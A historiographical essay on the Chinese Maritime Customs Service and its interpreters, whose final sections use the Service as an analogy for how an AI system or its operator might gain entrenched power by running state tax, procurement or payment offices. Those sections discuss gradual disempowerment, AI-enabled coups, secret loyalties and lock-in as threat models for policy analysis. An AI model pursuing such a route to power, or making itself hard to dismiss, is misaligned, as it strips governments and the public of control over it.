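John King Fairbank, who founded the study of modern China at Harvard, had close links with the Service's own historians. As a student in England he sought out Morse, who guided his early research. In 1975 he and two colleagues published Hart's letters to Campbell, with an introduction by Lester Knox Little, the last foreign Inspector General.

Fairbank's *Trade and Diplomacy on the China Coast* (1953) covered the treaty ports from 1842 to 1854, ending with the foreign inspectors at Shanghai. In a 1957 essay he proposed the word "synarchy", meaning joint rule, for the administration that Chinese and foreigners shared under the treaties. He argued that this was an old Chinese practice, since conquerors from beyond the frontier had repeatedly governed China together with Chinese officials. The Manchus, who founded the Qing dynasty, had put Manchu and Chinese ministers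 side by side at the head of the same boards. In Fairbank's view, the British and other Westerners joined the same kind of mixed ruling class in the nineteenth century, mainly through the Customs Service.

The theory helps to explain why the Qing accepted the Service so quickly. The court, itself of foreign origin, had no rule against employing outsiders, and it could fit an Inspector General into a system of appointments, reports and ranks that it already understood. The theory also gives Chinese officials a part in the story. At Shanghai in 1854 the superintendent, Wu Jianzhang, appointed the inspectors, and they worked under his name.

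The comparison with the Manchus is weaker on the law. A Manchu official who stole from the treasury answered to the emperor, whereas a British commissioner answered to the British consul. When the Zongli Yamen dismissed Lay in 1863 over his fleet, it remarked that a Chinese subject would have faced punishment, then paid him off. The Manchus also had nowhere else to go if the dynasty fell, but Hart's officers could go home, and their governments could deal with whoever came next.

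Hans van de Ven criticised Fairbank on different grounds in *Breaking with the Past* (2014). He thought Fairbank was naive about the politics around the Service and faulted him for not tracing the money. He also thought Fairbank paid too little attention to quarrels among the foreigners and between Chinese officials and Manchu aristocrats. The word "synarchy" tends to hide such quarrels. In the dispute over transit passes, for example, the foreign commissioners and the court in Beijing were often aligned against the provincial governors.

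### The Chinese Marxist reading

Chinese Marxists called the same situation "semi-colonial". Lenin had used the term for countries on the way to becoming colonies. According to Osterhammel, in *Semi-Colonialism and Informal Empire in Twentieth-Century China* (1986), Chinese writers gave it a new meaning in their debates of the 1930s, when they had to explain a society whose old order was breaking up without capitalism taking its place. They called this society "semi-feudal and semi-colonial" and treated it as a distinct type. In 1939 Mao Zedong listed control of the customs among the means by which foreign powers had brought China to this condition.

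The economist Wang Yanan developed the theory most fully. He held that foreign power in China relied on Chinese landlords, officials and compradors, the Chinese agents of foreign firms. These groups' interests could differ from the foreigners' on particular matters, but their position depended on the foreign presence. On this reading, Prince Gong's willing appointment of Hart does not count against the theory, because a semi-colonial government would be expected to have ministers who found a man like Hart useful.

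After 1949 the People's Republic held the Service's archive, and in 1957 its historians began publishing selections from it in a series called *Imperialism and the Chinese Maritime Customs*. The volumes covered episodes such as the war with France, the loans after the war with Japan, the Boxer indemnity, the 1911 revolution, and the 1938 agreement in which Britain and Japan settled where Chinese duties should go. The Marxist reading is strongest for these episodes. Britain and Japan made the 1938 agreement without asking China, and Maze, who was supposed to be China's official, carried on in Shanghai under its terms.

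This reading is much less useful for explaining how the Chinese side used the Service. The court used it to get revenue that its own governors would have hidden. The Nationalists kept a foreign Inspector General after they had won the power to remove him, and in 1949 Zhou Enlai, who opposed imperialism, encouraged the Chinese staff to think they could stay. Osterhammel also criticizes the method of this school because its writers could show that China was poor and that foreigners were present, but often assumed that the foreigners had caused the poverty.

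Chang's *Sir Robert Hart and the Writing of Modern Chinese History* (2020) describes a highly political argument, from about 1957 to 1995, between historians in the People's Republic and Western historians. The Western historians drew on Hart's 77 volumes of diaries in Belfast and his letters to Campbell, while the Chinese historians drew on the office files and telegrams, which few foreigners could see.

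The argument cooled as the documents became widely available. In 1990 a Beijing press published its own edition of the correspondence between Hart and Campbell, and one of the editors later wrote a memoir of exchanging letters with Fairbank about the project. Historians of the customs held three international conferences between the late 1980s and 1995.

Chen Shiqi of Xiamen University was the leading Chinese historian of the Service in these years. He still placed it in semi-colonial China under foreign domination, but he wrote its history as that of an institution with its own rules, staff and departments. He also discussed the harbours, lighthouses and postal service, which earlier writers had passed over or treated as cover for control. His revision changed the tone more than the framework, since someone can accept that the lighthouses were useful and still hold that foreigners should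 not have been running them.

### Esherick's attack

American historians took up the quarrel during the Vietnam War. In December 1972 the *Bulletin of Concerned Asian Scholars*, a journal founded by opponents of the prevailing scholarship on Asia, published Joseph Esherick's "Harvard on China: The Apologetics of Imperialism", which attacked Fairbank and the scholars around him. Esherick charged that their idea of "synarchy" made a system imposed by force look like a partnership, and that they treated the damage done by imperialism as a Chinese failure to modernise. In the same issue, Andrew Nathan argued that the effects of imperialism were much harder to establish.

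Esherick was right that the word leaves out the circumstances in which the partnership began. Chinese officials were hardly in a position to refuse when they accepted foreign inspectors at Shanghai during a rebellion, or a uniform customs system at every port during a war they were losing.

But we can't infer from coercion at the start how the office behaved for the next thirty years. In 1862 Frederick Bruce backed the customs' seizure of the *Pearl* against his own consul. In the same decade British merchants went to court to escape the customs and mostly lost. If the Service had been merely an instrument of British trade, British traders would have had less reason to fight it. Esherick could answer that a government may restrain its merchants to keep a system that suits it, which is close to what Bruce thought he was doing.

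### Informal empire as a matter of degree

Osterhammel sorted the literature into three arguments: that imperialism had held China back, that it had brought China the means to modernise, and that it had hardly affected China at all. He thought all three relied on a few facts arranged to suit a theory. He proposed asking how closely China at a given time matched an "ideal type" of informal empire, a deliberately simplified description against which a historian can measure a real case.

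His ideal type has ten features, which he suggested could serve as a sliding scale. The stronger country does not rule the weaker one but can veto its domestic policies and guide its foreign policy. It also has military influence there. Its businesses are well established in the weaker country and dominate the fastest-growing sectors, and capital flows in from outside. Foreign banks control much of the public finances. Local rulers cooperate, the stronger country backs its preferred candidates in struggles for power, and the local elite partly shares the foreigners' view of the world.

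Four of these features bear directly on the customs. Set against the record at three dates, they move a long way.

| Feature of informal empire | 1885 | 1925 | 1935 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto over policy at home | Over the tariff and taxes on foreign goods | Also over spending the customs surplus | No longer over either |
| Foreign control of public finance | Slight; Chinese banks held the duties | Strong; foreign banks held the duties, and Aglen managed domestic bonds | Weaker; creditors kept first claim, but the Central Bank held the duties |
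| Foreign armed force | Warships at the treaty ports | Warships, and troops in the capital | Still present, but the treaty powers were reluctant to use it |
| Backing for contenders | None needed; the Qing had no serious rival | Foreign ministers reserved the surplus for the government in Beijing | Japan ran its own client state in Manchuria |

The table is consistent with Osterhammel's judgment that foreign informal influence peaked between 1911 and 1931. It also helps to settle some apparent contradictions among the historians he cites. Britten Dean denied that Britain had an informal empire in China before 1870, while David McLean and Peter Cain found one in the twenty years before the First World War. These findings can both be true because they cover different periods.

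Osterhammel also adopted Ronald Robinson's idea that collaboration was a kind of bargaining. Chinese officials could use the threat of resistance to demand more in return for their cooperation. How much they got depended on the gap in power, on whether they could find support elsewhere, and on how much public support they would lose at home by cooperating. Prince Gong bargained from a far better position in the 1860s than Wang Jingwei did under Japanese occupation in 1940, so it makes little sense to judge them both simply as collaborators.

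Osterhammel's scheme, however, has no clear place for the Customs Service. He lists the customs among the phenomena of imperialism in China, as a case of "de facto foreign control", but his model divides the foreign presence into businesses and the diplomats and armed forces that protect them. An office of foreigners on the Chinese payroll belongs to neither group. He also says that the model is essentially static and gives snapshots, so it can show that the Service of 1925 differed from that of 1885, but not how it changed.

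Osterhammel also complained that historians called China "semi-colonial" without thinking much about what the label implied. Bryna Goodman, a historian of Shanghai, took up this complaint in *Improvisations on a Semicolonial Theme*, asking what difference it made that China never became a subject nation and kept sovereignty over nearly all its territory. In the history of the customs, one difference is that a colony's government could not have dismissed Lay or Aglen, or signed the 1928 treaties that gave China back its tariff.

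### Hart as an employee of the Qing

The historians who returned to the Service in the 2000s paid more attention to the Chinese government that employed it. Horowitz (2006), in *Politics, Power and the Chinese Maritime Customs*, asked how Hart, who was 28 when the Yamen made him Inspector General, became so powerful. He began with a memorandum that Hart submitted to his superiors in the Yamen on 6 November 1865, criticising corruption and inefficiency at every level of government and calling for tax reform. When the court sent Hart's proposals to senior provincial officials the next year, most reacted with hostility, and Hart could do nothing about it.

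Earlier historians tended to describe Hart as either an unselfish helper of China or a servant of British imperialism. Horowitz did neither, as the introduction to that year's papers on Hart, *Robert Hart and the Chinese Maritime Customs Service*, points out. He treated Hart as an ambitious official in the politics of the Qing capital who needed patrons and could lose them. Unlike the older descriptions, this explains why Hart kept the Service out of the hands of British diplomats and undermined his possible successors. He did both because his position depended on the Yamen's trust.

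Within China, Hart sided with the central government. His influence was in Beijing, and he had little to gain from the provincial governors, who were taking a growing part in foreign policy towards the end of the century. A strong central government served both the dynasty and his own position as Inspector General, so it is hard to tell which he had in mind at any given time.

The weakness of this reading is that Hart's loyalty was seldom tested. For most of his career the Qing court and the British government both wanted a solvent China that kept the treaties and collected its duties honestly, so he could serve one without offending the other. In 1885 he accepted the post of British minister in Beijing, then changed his mind, and neither government seems to have thought the appointment absurd. *Yorgos Moraitis on Robert Hart and his Loyalties, Neither Chinese Nor British* describes him as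 a hybrid who served the dynasty and spread Western influence at the same time. That description is fair, but it does not show what he would have done if forced to choose between the two governments.

### Van de Ven's state-builder

Van de Ven makes the larger claim that the Service helped bring about a modern Chinese nation-state. In his account, it grew up between weak Chinese governments and overstretched empires, and took on whatever work it found there. It ran harbours and quarantine, lit the coast, managed bonds and even bought warships. Like Horowitz, he sees the change from Lay to Hart as decisive, because under Hart the Service became more of a Chinese institution and less of a British instrument.

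The best support for him comes from 1929. When China recovered the right to set its tariff, it already had an office in every important port that could put the new rates into effect, and import duty more than doubled within a year. A government that had to create a customs service from nothing would have waited much longer for the money. Van de Ven thinks Aglen's cautious management of the revenue also helped prepare the ground for the Nationalists, who had hated him.

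It is less clear that the Service was building a Chinese state when it did these things. Aglen kept the revenue together to pay creditors, and the Nationalists could use it only after they took custody of it from the Inspector General. The tariff itself came from military victory and the treaties that followed. Van de Ven's case also rests on files the Service wrote about itself. These are full of the language of public duty, which an administrator who wants to keep his office will often use sincerely.

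Van de Ven's favourite illustration of how cosmopolitan the Service was comes from 1937. When Japan invaded, Maze was in Britain for the coronation of George VI, and his Japanese deputy, Hirokichi Kishimoto, was in charge. Kishimoto passed on the orders of his Chinese superior to the customs staff dealing with the invasion, many of whom were Japanese. This was remarkable, but four years later Kishimoto accepted the post of Inspector General from a client government of the Japanese army. The Service's ethos could outweigh a man's nationality for a time, but not once his own country's army controlled the building.

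### Kent on coercion through rules

Stacie Kent's *Coercive Commerce* (2025) shifts attention from the men who ran the Service to the commercial treaties and the regulations that grew out of them. Kent argues that these changed how Qing officials governed, because officials could meet their obligations only by making the country a space through which goods and capital could move on predictable terms. In her account, transit passes and customs declarations did more to bring this about than gunboats did.

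Provincial officials could give up tax revenue without anyone threatening them. Suppose a merchant with a transit pass brings cotton cloth to an inland tax barrier, where the tax officer has soldiers to pay. If the officer stops the cloth anyway, the merchant complains to his consul, who writes to the superintendent. The minister in Beijing then raises the matter with the Yamen, which asks the governor to explain himself. After enough of these letters, it is easier to let the cloth through untaxed, and over the years provincial officials largely did so.

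Kent's approach explains why so much foreign influence survived in quiet years and why it reached places ships could not. It also fits Keller and Shiue's finding that consulates with fuller legal powers had a larger effect on credit. And it can account for Hart's apparent independence from Britain. If the rules already favoured foreign trade, an Inspector General could apply them impartially and foreign trade would still benefit.

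The treaty provisions still had to be enforced, however. All of them were in force at Shanghai in the winter of 1853–1854, when ships sailed without paying duties and nobody stopped them. It took a second campaign to put into effect the treaty of 1858, which was the basis for the passes. Paperwork also seems to have mattered less after the fall of the Qing, the period with which Kent's book ends. Osterhammel notes that German trade in China prospered from the mid-1920s, after Germany had lost extraterritoriality, and that the big foreign firms increasingly preferred private arrangements with Chinese officials to invoking the treaties.

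### Did the Inspector General obey?

Much of this disagreement depends on what an Inspector General did when his employer, the Chinese government, wanted something that he or the foreign powers did not. Fairbank's view of the Service as a partnership and Horowitz's view of the Inspector General as an employee both imply that he gave way. The Marxist reading and Esherick's imply that he sided with the foreigners. Only a few cases show clearly which he did.

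| Inspector General | What his Chinese employer wanted | What he did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay, 1863 | A fleet under Chinese command | Held out for a veto over its orders | The Yamen dismissed him |
| Hart, 1906 | The Service under a new tax bureau | Kept quiet while foreign diplomats protested | He stayed in office |
| Aglen, 1927 | A new surtax, which Japan opposed | Refused to collect it | The cabinet dismissed him |
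| Maze, 1929–1930 | Patrol rights in Hong Kong waters | Pressed the British authorities for them | Britain refused, and he stayed in office |
| Maze, 1937 | His office moved inland | Stayed in occupied Shanghai | He kept his post until the Japanese took the settlement in 1941 |

The cases divide better by whether the Chinese government had the power to remove the Inspector General than by whether he was loyal, since Maze was loyal at one time and disloyal at another. The government dismissed Lay and Aglen, who had defied it, while it still controlled the appointment. By 1937 it had lost Shanghai, and Maze disobeyed it and kept his post. The dismissals are harder for Esherick to explain than for Horowitz, because the government should not have been able to remove the head of a foreign-controlled office so easily. But both came when foreign opposition was weak or divided. In 1863 the British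 minister was glad to see Lay go, and in 1927 Britain had just recommended the tax that Aglen refused to collect. No Chinese government ever dismissed an Inspector General when the powers were united behind him and ready to act.

Hart's silence in 1906 is weaker evidence than it might seem. Moving the Service to another ministry left his powers over the staff almost untouched, so he lost little by not speaking out. If the new bureau had ordered him to appoint Chinese commissioners, his answer would be much stronger evidence.

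### Could it have lasted without force?

Each school can find evidence for its answer because some parts of the arrangement depended on force more than others. The treaty tariff depended on force most. China accepted the tariff after losing a war, tried repeatedly to change it, and got rid of it within two years of having a government that the powers did not want to fight.

Foreign custody of the money began in 1911 with the consent of both sides in the revolution, but by 1923 it took warships to keep Sun Yat-sen from the Canton custom house. In Manchuria in 1932, the Service had the same rules and reputation as elsewhere, but the powers sent only letters, and China lost the custom houses there. This episode is the hardest to explain for anyone who thinks that honesty or paperwork protected the Service.

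The foreign staff was the part of the arrangement that depended least on force. Hart did not need a foreign squadron to keep his job from the 1860s to the 1890s, and the Nationalists went on employing Maze after they had gained control of the tariff and the revenue. This evidence supports Horowitz and van de Ven. Their critics can fairly reply that a foreign head was useful partly because of extraterritoriality, which rested on treaties China had not signed freely.

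### The years each historian had in mind

Several of these disputes would narrow if each historian had specified the period a claim covered. Fairbank based his picture on the years up to 1854, when a Chinese superintendent and three foreign inspectors did share an office, and then extended it to the whole treaty century. Horowitz's argument about Hart mainly concerns the 1860s, when the Yamen was Hart's only employer and no large loan yet backed his position. The Chinese document series concentrated on wars, loans and indemnities, when foreign governments had most reason to interfere. Kent's case is strongest for the decades when consuls and the Yamen were still arguing over what the treaties meant.

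Van de Ven's book covers the Service's whole history, but his claim that the Service held China together is about a few crises, most of them after 1911. Osterhammel is the only one of these historians who set out to say when foreign influence was greatest, and he chose 1911 to 1931. Aglen's phrase about a state within the state also describes the Service after the 1911 revolution. Writers who apply it to Hart's Service credit him with a power over the revenue that he never had.

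## Could an AI gain power through administrative offices? What the case supports

For most of a century, foreigners ran one of China's main revenue offices, though no foreign power governed China. An AI system, or whoever controls it, might gain lasting power in a similar way, by being trusted to run a state's tax, payment or purchasing systems.

The argument is roughly that an AI system could gain power by taking over routine government work. A government first gives it a task such as scoring bids for contracts, because it is faster than the officials and has no use for bribes. It does the work well, so the government gives it more and stops training people to do it. After some years nobody else can run the office. Ministers then avoid quarrelling with the system's operator, because a quarrel could delay salaries or tax receipts. They keep their titles, as the Chinese superintendents of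 customs did, and no force is used.

The operator could be the AI itself, pursuing its own aims, or a company or politician whose instructions the AI follows. The Customs Service had a similar division. Hart and Aglen wanted to protect their office, while the British government wanted to protect trade, and these aims often coincided, but not always.

### Why a strong party might want an office

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources big enough to let its holder dominate the world. A party with that lead could take power openly, so it is not obvious why it would seek control of a tax office.

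One reason to seek control of an office instead of a whole state is that it takes less money and effort. A ruler has to run the courts and the police and put down revolts, whereas an office inside someone else's government comes with staff, a budget and a public used to paying. Open seizure also gives opponents a reason to unite. Britain got most of what its merchants wanted in China without ruling it.

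Britain never had a decisive strategic advantage over China. Although it ruled the sea, the forts at Dagu drove off its squadron in 1859. The customs case is therefore evidence about a party whose lead is large but not overwhelming. An AI with a decisive advantage could ignore a letter of dismissal, so an office is more useful to a weaker AI, which could gain information and allies from it while still too weak to win a fight.

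### What people have written about AI and slow loss of control

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence over the main systems of their society little by little, until the loss became an existential catastrophe. Current trends and incentives would be enough to cause this, without a hostile AI, a single great leap in capability, or anyone planning it. If one ministry replaces its clerks with AI to save money, little changes, but every ministry has the same reason to do so.

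*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The history of the customs casts doubt on a different assumption, that a loss of control is permanent. China recovered control of its tariff and custody of the customs money between 1928 and 1932.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, is about people who do plan to take power. Even dictators need soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders. A leader who replaced them with AI systems loyal only to him would not need their cooperation. In one scenario, a popular president puts AI systems throughout the executive branch, tells them to prioritise his directives and allows only minimal legal checks. He uses administrative offices as a step towards a coup, whereas the Customs Service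 never tried to become the government. Forethought says the risk depends on AI far more capable than the systems of 2025.

The political scientist Allison Stanger compares AI companies with the East India Company in "The AI Raj", an essay in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. *India's Second Colonization*, a StratNews Global article that applies her essay to India, says she sees these firms taking on the work of governments in information, infrastructure and money. It also says the Company first gained its power by controlling trade routes and revenue systems rather than by conquest.

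This is doubtful, at least for the revenue. The Mughal emperor granted the East India Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes in 1765, the year after its army had defeated his at Buxar. The Company then held the money and could spend it on more soldiers. Robert Hart, who ran the Customs Service, had no army and did not hold the duties. These differences probably explain much of why a revenue office led to an empire in Bengal and not in China.

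The Customs Service seems to be missing from the writing on AI. It is arguably a better comparison than the East India Company for an AI working inside a government, because the Service was paid by the state whose revenue it assessed, while the Company worked for its shareholders.

### What AI systems did in public offices in 2025 and 2026

Suppose a town wants to resurface a road. An AI system could advise the town by drafting the specification or flagging a bid that looks rigged. It could also assess the bids by scoring them, decide who wins by awarding the contract without an official's approval, or pay the winner. An official who always approves the highest-scoring bid has in practice handed over the decision, but can still refuse to sign.

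In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, made an AI system called Diella a "minister" and said that it would manage and award all public tenders and that these would be completely free of corruption. Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* noted that the government had given no details of how people would supervise it. Before its appointment, Diella was a virtual assistant on the state's online portal that helped people obtain official documents with electronic stamps, and this is still most of what it has done. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026) reports over 3 million interactions and over 160,000 stamped documents.

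Albanian law allowed AI in procurement before the minister took office. An amendment in force since 20 March 2024 allows AI in several stages of a tender but does not specify the technology or who is responsible for it, according to European Movement Albania's *Working Group for Chapter 5* (2026), an account of a meeting with the Public Procurement Agency that June. The agency listed the planned uses, including estimating the value of contracts, drafting specifications, evaluating bids and handling complaints.

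All this still needed a new computer system. In 2026 the Albanian Council of Ministers published Rama's statement that experts had written 450 pages of specifications, that the World Bank had no objection to them, and that work on building the system could now start. Diella would collect each firm's documents from more than 40 public registers, so that no official could tamper with them, and would evaluate the offers. Anyone with a complaint could have the whole process checked by hand.

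Rama presented a new model of centralised purchasing on 17 November 2026, according to Koha Jonë's *Rama prezanton sistemin e ri të prokurimeve*, published that day. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* reports that AI would analyse risk and prepare documents, and that work on the new procurement system was only beginning. Rama also announced a second AI system, Gjoni, to work alongside Diella. In Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, he says that, contrary to what was said when he first put the idea forward, the process "will not be closed off on Diella's screen". MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* had already reported, citing the head of AI at the state's IT agency, that Diella would not run procurement alone. Fourteen months after Diella was announced as a minister, Albania still had no system through which the AI could award a contract.

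Elsewhere, AI mostly did preparatory work. *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, 2026) cites an OECD survey in which 54 percent of procurement AI systems helped with planning before a tender, 31 percent with the tender itself and 4 percent with operations. In Brazil, the federal comptroller's system, Alice, looks for signs of fraud. The Portuguese Court of Auditors uses AI to check past contracts. Public bodies in the Netherlands and other EU countries went further and used AI to filter applicants for social aid, but withdrew it when they found that it discriminated.

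China's customs administration uses AI too. The World Customs Organization (WCO), an intergovernmental body, sent a study mission there, which led to its *Case study on the adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2026). The WCO magazine describes Chinese customs using big data and AI to identify risks. If this means picking out containers for officers to open, it counts as advice.

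Kosovo has given software power over public money. Albeu's *Kosovo prepares to modernize public procurement as signed contracts fall* (2026) explains that the procurement platform checks the treasury's system to see whether the budget has funds for a tender. When a public body publishes the tender, the platform reserves the money, and nobody can spend it on anything else until the procedure ends. Public bodies signed some 30 to 35 percent fewer contracts in the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier, and the regulator's chair attributes the fall to the link with the treasury. The article does not suggest that the platform uses AI. A fixed rule that can reserve money seems to have changed more than Albania's minister has.

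| Step | Tender for a road | Customs Service | Software in 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising | Drafting the specification, flagging a suspect bid | Hart's memoranda to the Zongli Yamen | AI in Brazil, Portugal and China |
| Assessing | Scoring the bids | Working out the duty on a cargo | AI planned in Albania, withdrawn from social aid in the Netherlands |
| Deciding | Awarding the contract | Ruling on a disputed confiscation, usually the superintendent's job | AI promised in Albania in 2025, then qualified |
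| Paying | Sending the money | Aglen's payments to creditors after 1911 | Ordinary software reserves funds in Kosovo |

European law also treats these steps differently. According to Brojka, the EU's AI Act may exempt a procurement system from the duties for high-risk AI if it does a narrow procedural task or prepares work that a person later reviews. An AI that scores bids for an official to approve could qualify, though the official might approve every score. Albania, which hopes to join the EU by 2030, is not yet bound by the Act.

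### How far the likeness goes

The Customs Service began in a breakdown of order. ant e's *Legal Order from Disorder* (2026), an article on an academic blog, calls it "born of legal disorder" because it followed rebellions and invasions. Wu Jianzhang, the superintendent at Shanghai, was a refugee with no custom house when he agreed to foreign inspectors. Albania's government, by contrast, was functioning, although the country has a corruption problem, and Brojka cites the prosecution of 30 former high officials. By the government's own figures, only 23.5 percent of contracts had a single bidder, against an EU average of 32.3 percent. The government could spend months on specifications and change its mind about how much to hand over.

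A party that wants an office may also help cause the breakdown. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) retells a cartoon in which a superintelligent yogurt gives the American government a plan to pay off the national debt, knowing that the government will not follow it exactly. The economy collapses, and the yogurt demands supreme executive power in return for fixing it. Carvalho suggests that the yogurt may stand for the people who will control AI. Something milder happened at Shanghai. The consuls' neutrality had kept Wu from reopening his custom house, and in 1854 the consuls offered to let him reopen it with foreign staff.

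An operator that knows more than its employer is harder to control, and an AI could have a larger advantage of this kind than Hart did. The Yamen could check the commissioners' figures against the superintendents', but in Albania's plan one system would gather the firms' documents, estimate the price and evaluate the offers. The complete record that the government promises would be better evidence than a customs examiner's word. Still, someone has to read it, and Brojka told the meeting in June that Albanian institutions had limited capacity to audit algorithms. She also warns that an AI trained on past awards could go on favouring firms that originally won by bribery. The paperwork would still look correct, as it would if a bribed customs examiner had miscounted a cargo.

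The loan contracts of the 1890s made it costly for China to change the Service, because they promised creditors that its administration would stay as it was. The World Bank and the EU both influence Albania's procurement, but they have asked for standards that any competent operator could meet. Supplier lock-in is a closer parallel. If only the supplier can read the data or maintain the system, a government may keep the supplier because changing would cost too much, which is also why the Qing kept the commissioners after 1896. But the bondholders had a contract to rely on, and a locked-in government can get out by paying for a new system.

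In 1923 foreign warships protected Aglen's accounts at Canton. None of the AI systems described above has similar force behind it. Carvalho thinks AI companies could one day get power from being able to withdraw applications that a country cannot manage without, which would affect it as a national strike does. The customs staff had a little of this power but could not use it well. When Lay resigned in 1860, not all his colleagues followed him.

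Chinese governments dismissed both Lay and Aglen, and each time someone who already worked in the Service took over. The Dutch case shows that governments can also dismiss an AI, but how easily they can do so depends on who is left to do the work. In June 2026 Albania had 904 certified procurement officials, and the agency was still training more. If the training stopped, dismissing Diella would become harder every year, even if the law did not change.

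### Many offices at once

The comparison may make AI look safer than it is, because the Customs Service was one organisation and an AI could be in every office at once. Forethought estimates that by 2030 AI companies could probably run millions or billions of copies of a system, if each needed no more computation than a human brain. One company's model could then assess taxes, pay pensions, score bids and audit all three. The Yamen could check a foreign commissioner's figures against a Chinese superintendent's because the two men had different employers and careers. If copies of one model produced both sets, agreement between them would be very weak evidence that the figures were right.

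Copies of an AI would also be less likely than Lay's colleagues to break ranks. Forethought is particularly concerned about secret loyalties, in which someone builds an AI to serve him while it appears to serve the public. Since a whole AI workforce could come from a few systems, compromising those few might be enough to control it. Forethought recommends, among other remedies, that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers.

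The customs record offers only a limited test of this reply. The Service took on other work, such as managing government bonds, which made its head harder to remove, but the cabinet still dismissed Aglen in 1927. It could do so because the rest of the state did not depend on him. Other people, mostly warring generals, controlled the army, the courts and the land tax. No Chinese government ever had to dismiss an official whose staff also ran its army and courts, so we cannot tell from the record whether one could have.

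### The lost wars

The most serious objection to using this case is that the Service's power came from wars China had lost. The treaty tariff, the uniform customs system and the foreign creditors' claim on the revenue all followed defeats. When Hart had only his own standing to rely on, as when he proposed tax reforms in 1865, provincial officials could dismiss his advice. On this reading, the Service shows how a victor can use an office to benefit from its victory, but it is not an example of an office producing power on its own.

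This is mostly right, but it leaves out that Hart, without naval backing, gained a free hand with his staff and more than forty years in the post. An AI that did good work for a government able to replace it might come to hold a similar position, with real influence but far short of control over the state.

Some other pressure could take the place of a war. Forethought imagines a government rushing AI into its army because a rival is doing the same, then finding that nobody has settled whether the AI should obey the law or the head of state when the two conflict. In administration, the nearest equivalent to the promises of the 1890s would be a trade treaty or loan contract that barred a government from changing its AI supplier.
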